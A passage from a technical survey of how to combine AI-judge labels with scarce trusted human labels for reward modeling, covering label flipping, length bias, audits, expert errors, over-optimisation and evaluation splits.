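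Xu and colleagues took their "human" labels from the public datasets rather than collecting new ones. They then reversed every label contradicted by a reward model trained on those datasets, which changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. This step, which they took from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, improved the trained policies from 51.0% to 55.7% on dialogue. But it also makes the reference labels unusually consistent and easy for another reward model to learn. The experiments therefore show that 6–7% of the labels can be enough to recover crowd opinion as corrected by a reward model. Real annotators are less consistent, so recovering their opinions might require a larger share of trusted labels.

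It is also unclear how much selection matters. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on dialogue from 75.0% to 87.7%. When people checked the selected pairs but the system didn't repeat those pairs or drop doubtful ones, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels (75.7%). The random baseline mixed randomly chosen human labels with AI labels, apparently without either step, so its poor results may have little to do with which pairs people checked.

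Automatic flipping rests on the premise that the AI judge is right about the easy pairs and that these dominate what the reward model learns. A strongly contradicted label is then probably a mistake. If the length-biased judge labels all 21,000 pairs, the ideal model sorts them like this:

| Margin | Judge's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | Longer answer, correctly | 13,965 |
| 0.2 | Longer answer, wrongly | 3,465 |
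| −0.2 | Shorter answer, correctly | 2,835 |
| −2.9 | Shorter answer, wrongly | 735 |

Here the flips would be right, because the labels at −2.9 are all wrong. The expert would then start on the labels at −0.2, which are all correct, and could check 1,000 pairs without finding an error. The method might still succeed, because all 1,000 checked labels favour the shorter answer and, with each one repeated four times, they would outnumber the 3,465 wrong labels on pairs of this kind.

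The premise fails for a model that has learned only length. Its margin is 1.6 whenever the judge picked the longer answer and −1.6 whenever the judge picked the shorter one. The system could then flip every verdict that favoured the shorter answer, though most of those verdicts are correct, and all the labels would favour the longer one. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have users check a sample of under 0.1% of the data, drawn from the pairs with the largest margins. About four labels in a sample of 20 would be wrong, which is unlikely to alarm users when the judge has a 20% flip rate.

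*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar filter for robots. A vision-language model compares clips of a robot's behaviour, and the resulting labels train a reward model. The system keeps labels with a low loss, flips those with a very high loss, and sends a random sample of the rest to people for labelling. Fine-tuning on these human labels also improves the vision-language model. On five simulated manipulation tasks, the method matched or beat earlier methods with about half the human feedback. The filter relies on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. Labels that are wrong because of a length bias also follow a general pattern, so they would have a low loss and nobody would check them.

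### Cheaper questions for people

People can also give judgements that are cheaper to collect than labels. In *Labels or Preferences?*, two AI models each propose a value for an item, such as a politeness score for an email. A person can either work out the true score or just say which proposal is closer to it. The method, preference-calibrated active learning, sets each item's chance of getting each kind of judgement to minimise the variance of the final estimate.

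If the budget doesn't depend on the item, there is a simple condition for buying some of the cheap comparisons:

price of a true label / price of a comparison > information added by a true label / information added by a comparison

If a true label costs ten times as much as a comparison but adds only four times as much information beyond what the free AI outputs already reveal, some of the labeling budget should go to comparisons. Some true labels are still needed, because a comparison shows which proposal is closer but not how far off both are. The variance therefore grows without limit as the share of true labels falls to zero.

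In simulations, most of the improvement came from choosing the mix well, and choosing individual items added a little more. On 5,512 online requests with politeness ratings, both versions gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only true labels. But the comparisons in that test came from the existing ratings, and the method estimated a regression coefficient instead of training a reward model.

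When two AI judges disagree about which answer in a preference pair is better, asking which judge is right takes as much work as asking for the true label, because the two questions are equivalent. When the judges agree, the question provides no information, so no number of these comparisons can detect a bias that both judges share.

### Whose preferences the labels serve

A rule that minimises average error can neglect a small group of people whom the judge understands badly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study this for models that predict the preferences of different users. One language model supplies the cheap labels, and three stronger ones estimate where it goes wrong. If the cheap labeller gives an answer a probability p of being preferred, and the stronger models give it μ on average, the expected squared error is

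μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.2 the score is 0.65, while a pair on which the cheap labeller is unsure (p = 0.5) always scores 0.25. The rule therefore ranks a confident mistake above an uncertain guess, provided that the stronger models don't make the same mistake. If they do, and μ is also 0.9, the score drops to 0.09 and the pair goes unchecked.

The table shows how accurate the labels were after each method had obtained true labels for 20% of the pairs, averaged over four collections of simulated users. The score is 100 minus the average squared error in percent, and the last column covers only the tenth of users with the least accurate labels.

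| Selection method | All users | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| Random | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| Uncertainty of the cheap labeller | 86.5 | 82.2 |
| Disagreement among the stronger models | 87.1 | 83.6 |
| Expected error | 90.1 | 87.4 |
| Best possible choice | 96.6 | 94.3 |

Choosing items for trusted labels by uncertainty raised the average but hardly helped the worst-served users, while choosing them by expected error helped both. The "true" preferences in these datasets are synthetic, so other language models may find them easier to predict than real people's preferences.

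Ding and colleagues then multiply each pair's expected error by two priorities. One is a fixed weight for groups the developer considers important, and the other rises as the labels for a user become less accurate. In their main setting, a user with a score of 75 gets about 1.6 times the priority of one with a score of 85. They prove that without such priorities, maximising average accuracy can leave a group's labels arbitrarily poor even when the budget could cover everyone's minimum needs.

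The priorities had a large effect on the labels. Doubling the weight of a random tenth of users, with no extra priority for badly served ones, sent more than a third of the budget to that tenth and raised its score by nine to ten points, while the scores for all users and for the worst-served fell. The trained policies changed much less. In two collections, each measure of how well a policy predicted users' preferences varied by at most 0.13 points across four settings of the priorities, whereas choosing pairs by expected error beat random choice by at least 0.37 points. The developer's choice of whom to favour may therefore matter less to the final policy than its effect on the labels suggests.

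### Random audits

One reason to send the expert some random pairs is that the judge can be confident and wrong. Every selection rule relies on a guess about where the judge fails, and only labels collected independently of that guess can show that the guess is wrong. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) recommends checking whether the errors in the labelled sample represent those in the whole pool, and whether they differ between groups. In the running example, 200 random labels split by length would reveal the length bias and cost $1,000.

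Sargent and colleagues prove that as long as the judge is imperfect, no standard estimator can remain reliable if random sampling falls to zero. A better judge reduces the amount of random sampling required, but some is still needed.

Most labels in a random audit only confirm that the judge was right, and few catch rare failures. If a bias affects 1% of pairs, an audit of 200 pairs includes two affected pairs on average and has a 13% chance of including none. A developer who has already audited the same judge on similar prompts may learn little from another 200 labels.

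An audit uses up fewer labels than it seems to, however, because its labels can also serve in the correction or as test data. The blended rule of Zrnic and Candès gives every pair a minimum chance of selection. If a fifth of the 1,000 labels go to random pairs, no label can stand for more than 105 pairs, and the number of confidently misjudged medical pairs that reach the expert rises from about three to more than four. A fifth seems a sensible starting point for an unfamiliar judge. Zrnic and Candès default to half when they collect labels one at a time without earlier data.

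If the developer already suspects a rare failure, a separate sample of those cases works better than a larger random audit. The expert could label 100 of the 210 medical pairs, and the correction would count each label as 2.1 pairs. This would cost $500 and measure the judge's error rate on medical questions to within a few percentage points. A random audit would need about 10,000 labels to include 100 medical pairs.

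## When trusted labels are wrong, narrow or reused

Every method so far treats the expert's label as correct when the judge and the expert disagree about a pair. That is safe in the running example, where the expert is always right, but real experts make mistakes and disagree with one another. The answers they labelled may also be very different from the ones a trained policy writes. And a developer with few trusted labels will be tempted to train, tune and test on the same ones.

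### Labels that are wrong or contested

A trusted label is wrong if the expert would reverse it after a more careful check. It is contested if careful experts would still disagree about it. Anthropic's public dialogue data contains both kinds, although many experiments treat its crowd labels as correct.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues compared these labels with the preferences of eight leading reward models. All eight agreed with the label on only 37% of pairs. At least five disagreed with it on 26%, and all eight disagreed on 7%.

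Three people then judged 160 of the pairs again. These reviewers could also call both answers good or both bad, and they explained their choices. Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability from these explanations. The table gives each source's share of three groups of problem pairs.

| Source | Reviewers and all eight models rejected the label | Reviewers called both answers bad | Reviewers disagreed |
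|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question of personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

One label was clearly wrong. A user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the answer labelled as better suggested board games again, while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. A more careful labeller would fix this. But when the reviewers disagreed with one another, the cause was almost always a difference in taste, criteria or thresholds, which a more expensive expert would not settle. If both answers are bad, a forced choice may be little better than a coin flip, so Yeh and colleagues recommend letting labellers say that both are bad.

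They also used the eight models to revise the crowd's labels, reversing every label that all eight contradicted and dropping the harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the label. A policy trained on the revised labels won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons with a policy trained on the original labels. GPT-4o, another AI judge, decided the comparisons.

Reviewers supported a label more often when more of the committee's models did, which is some reason to trust the committee. But Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not match what people really prefer, and eight models that share a length bias could all contradict a correct label. A committee is therefore better for choosing which labels the expert should recheck than for replacing those labels.

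### People who disagree with themselves

People can also contradict their own earlier verdicts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated two requests for help sabotaging a reactor 100 and 0 for harmfulness, although the requests differed mainly in wording. Across prompts that meant the same thing, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

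These inconsistencies affected the overall results. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters were not necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model, and note that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes easier than judging abstract values.

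*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) studied comparisons with several labels per pair. Its method infers the most probable verdict on each pair (first answer, second answer or tie), estimates how often each annotator matches those verdicts, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Average reliability was 0.65 in MultiPref, whose 227 annotators included domain experts, and 0.62 in HelpSteer2, which supplied the expert pairs in the WorldPM tests. Random guessing would score 0.33. The method classed 29% and 32% of pairs in the two datasets as ties, compared with about 12% under a simple vote.

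Reliability here means agreement with an inferred consensus, so a bias that most annotators share would count as reliability. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record as a stand-in. Still, the ties suggest that many apparently definite labels record no clear preference. Dropping the ties and giving more weight to pairs that reliable annotators agreed on raised one DPO-trained model's win rate on a chatbot test from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered another's from 78.2% to 77.1%.

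### What a 5% expert error rate does

Suppose the expert is wrong on a share a of pairs, the judge is wrong on a share e, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

measured flip rate = e(1 − a) + a(1 − e) = a + (1 − 2a)e

If the measured flip rate is 20% and the expert's error rate a is 5%, the judge's true flip rate is (0.20 − 0.05)/0.90, or 16.7%. Of the 200 disagreements in 1,000 doubly labelled pairs, about 158 are the judge's mistakes and 42 are the expert's. A developer who always adopts the expert's label will replace about 42 correct labels with wrong ones.

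The distortion is larger for a more accurate judge. A judge that is wrong on 2% of pairs will appear to be wrong on 6.8%, and the expert will be wrong in almost three quarters of the disagreements. As AI judges improve, errors in the trusted labels will increasingly limit what a developer can measure.

Independent expert errors do little damage to the corrections for length bias. With a 5% expert error rate, the length-biased judge's measured flip rate is 6% (true rate 5%) when the expert prefers the longer answer and 59% (true rate 55%) when the expert prefers the shorter one. The corrected share of pairs in which the longer answer is better is 68% instead of 70%.

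Errors do more harm when the expert and the judge share them. Suppose the expert is still wrong on 5% of pairs, but in all of them the shorter answer is better and the judge also picked the longer one. The measured flip rate then falls to 15%, which makes the judge look better than it is, and the corrected share is 75%. Comparing this expert's labels with this judge's cannot reveal the problem.

A second expert can help find mistakes in the trusted labels. If two experts each make independent errors on 5% of pairs, they will disagree on 9.5%, or about 19 pairs in a sample of 200. That sample costs $1,000 in the running example. Some of the disagreements will usually be contested pairs rather than mistakes, so it is worth asking both experts for their reasons. For contested pairs, the developer can keep both labels and let the reward model learn an even split. The developer must decide separately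 whose preferences should count, because error rates can't determine that.

### Answers that nobody labelled

A trusted set is too narrow if it lacks the kinds of answers the reward model will later score. Even a set that was representative at the start can become too narrow, because training changes the policy's answers.

Suppose a reward model measures quality correctly but adds 0.2 points for every extra 100 words. In the labelled pairs, the better answer is always at least 1 point better in quality, and the lengths never differ by more than 300 words. The longer answer therefore gains at most 0.6 points over the shorter one, and the model ranks every pair correctly, including the held-out test pairs. But a policy that pads its answers with 1,000 words gains 2 points, enough to beat an answer that is a full point better. Testing on the held-out pairs could not have revealed this, because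 none contained that much padding.

Experiments on this problem, known as over-optimisation, usually replace people with a large "gold" reward model. A smaller reward model learns from the gold model's labels, the policy trains against the smaller model, and the gold model scores the policy's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a small model imitating a large one stands in for a large model imitating people. In the best-known experiments, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2022, the small model's score increasingly exceeded the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures over-optimisation by the gap between the two scores.

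Label noise makes this worse. Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained policies against two reward models, one fitted to clean labels and the other fitted after 30% of the labels had been flipped at random. The gold score kept rising with clean labels but fell late in training with noisy ones. The final win rates on helpfulness prompts were 74.3% with clean labels and 48.7% with noisy ones.

The policy trained on the noisy reward model also moved further from the reference model. With unlimited data, the main effect of random flips is to shrink score differences, which should have kept the policy closer. A more likely explanation is that the reward model had memorised some flipped labels, and the policy found answers that the reward model wrongly scored highly. The fall came late, so short runs can miss it. CleanRM's policy tests, for example, used only 20 updates.

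### Held-out accuracy and the trained policy

If held-out accuracy predicted how well a reward model trains a policy, a developer could simply pick the most accurate one. Several studies have found the link to be weak:

- *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared small reward models trained in the same way. The one with the highest validation loss did not suffer over-optimisation, while some with lower losses did.
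- *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models of similar accuracy that led to quite different policies.
- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found little or no correlation for DPO's implicit reward models.

A reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers may be more informative than its accuracy on a dataset's existing answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's existing answers but inaccurate on the policy's answers worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause over-optimisation.

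The most recent evidence comes from creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, then used them to compare the new stories a policy wrote throughout its training. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons. Within one judge's training run, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

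The gold judge may be misleading. It learned from Reddit votes, and it too gives only a verdict. It also belongs to the same model family as the other judges, so it may favour policies trained with similar ones. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line, which few readers would want. The study shows that a developer should not choose between two good reward models based on a difference of a few points in held-out accuracy. Accuracy may still be useful, since training the judges generally raised the policies' peak ratings.

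### Collecting fresh labels during training

The direct remedy is to label some of the trained policy's answers. Reweighting the old labels can't replace this. Wang, Zheng and colleagues instead adapt the reward model to tell a new policy's answers apart without new preference labels, and report improvement over three to four rounds. But a model that can tell new answers apart may still not rank them as an expert would.

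Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, they used a gold model to label the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained a new policy with a new reward model. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, although the gains faded after the third and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Combining the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

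In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) collected fresh labels continuously for a nine-billion-parameter policy. After every 64 comparisons, they updated both the reward model and the policy. In the best version, the policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, and they requested a label for the two whose ranking was most uncertain, as measured by disagreement among 100 small networks attached to the reward model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels of the initial policy's answers.

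Fresh answers explain only part of this tenfold saving, because the method also chose informative pairs and changed the policy update to prevent a late collapse. One large reward model simulated the training labels and produced the final scores, so the experiment involved no systematic labelling errors and no change of standard between training and testing. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate from their results to project a thousandfold saving at a million labels.

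The developer in the running example has too few trusted labels to collect them continuously, but could save 300 of the 1,000 until the first policy has been trained. If the judge's flip rate is still about 20%, 300 new pairs would estimate it with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. A rise to 30% would be easy to detect, and would mean that corrections based on the old answers would no longer be accurate.

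### One set of labels for three jobs

Grading a reward model on the same trusted labels that helped to build it tends to overstate its accuracy. A large model can memorise the pairs it trained on and score 100% on them. Using the labels to choose between finished models also inflates the winner's score. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, all with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 200 pairs. If their test errors were independent, the best version would be expected to score about 85%. Similar models tend to fail on the same pairs, which makes the overestimate smaller, but it would still be almost four points if the correlation between their errors were one half.

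A cleaning method can cause the same problem. Yeh and colleagues report 72% accuracy for a model trained and tested on the original Anthropic labels, and 83% for one trained and tested on their cleaned version. The cleaned test set is probably easier, because the committee that cleaned the training labels also removed or reversed test labels that conflicted with its judgments. The 11-point difference therefore does not measure how much the model improved.

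Raychev and colleagues used the same 1,000 story records to validate the gold judge, validate the smaller judges and supply prompts for testing policies. They warn that the results from these uses are not independent confirmations. Asghari and colleagues, by contrast, used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and another 1,000 for the final evaluation.

With 1,000 trusted labels, a reasonable split is 600 for training and correction, 200 for tuning and 200 for the final test. If 300 labels are reserved for the trained policy's answers, 100 can come from each group. A few precautions keep the groups separate:

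- Split by prompt, so that two pairs with the same or nearly the same prompt never end up in different groups.
- Choose the test pairs at random, even if the expert's other pairs were selected for their uncertainty.
- Count examples shown to the AI judge, or used to adjust its instructions, as training data.
- Run the final test once. If the result leads to further changes, those pairs have become tuning data.

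The developer can make better use of the 600 training pairs by rotating which ones are held out. The developer divides the pairs into five parts, trains on four, measures errors on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been held out once. Each label then contributes to both training and measurement, but never for the same model. This takes five training runs, and the developer must still exclude the final test pairs from all of them.

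### How much 200 test pairs can show

A reward model gets 160 of 200 test pairs right. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for its accuracy, overall and on two smaller groups of pairs.

| Test pairs | Correct | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 160 (80%) | 74% to 85% |
| Shorter answer better (60) | 48 (80%) | 68% to 88% |
| Medical questions (2) | 2 (100%) | 34% to 100% |

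These intervals account only for random variation in which test pairs were drawn. If the expert mislabels 5% of the test pairs, independently of the model's errors, a perfect reward model will score 95% on average, and one with a true accuracy of 80% will score 77%. Adding more test pairs would narrow the intervals without correcting this bias.

Comparisons between policies are just as uncertain. Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger judge to compare stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. The policies trained by verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%), so either side could have a clear advantage. Narrowing the interval to five points each way would take almost 400 comparisons, which would cost nearly $2,000 at the expert's price of $5 each. That is about 40% of what the developer paid for all 1,000 trusted labels.
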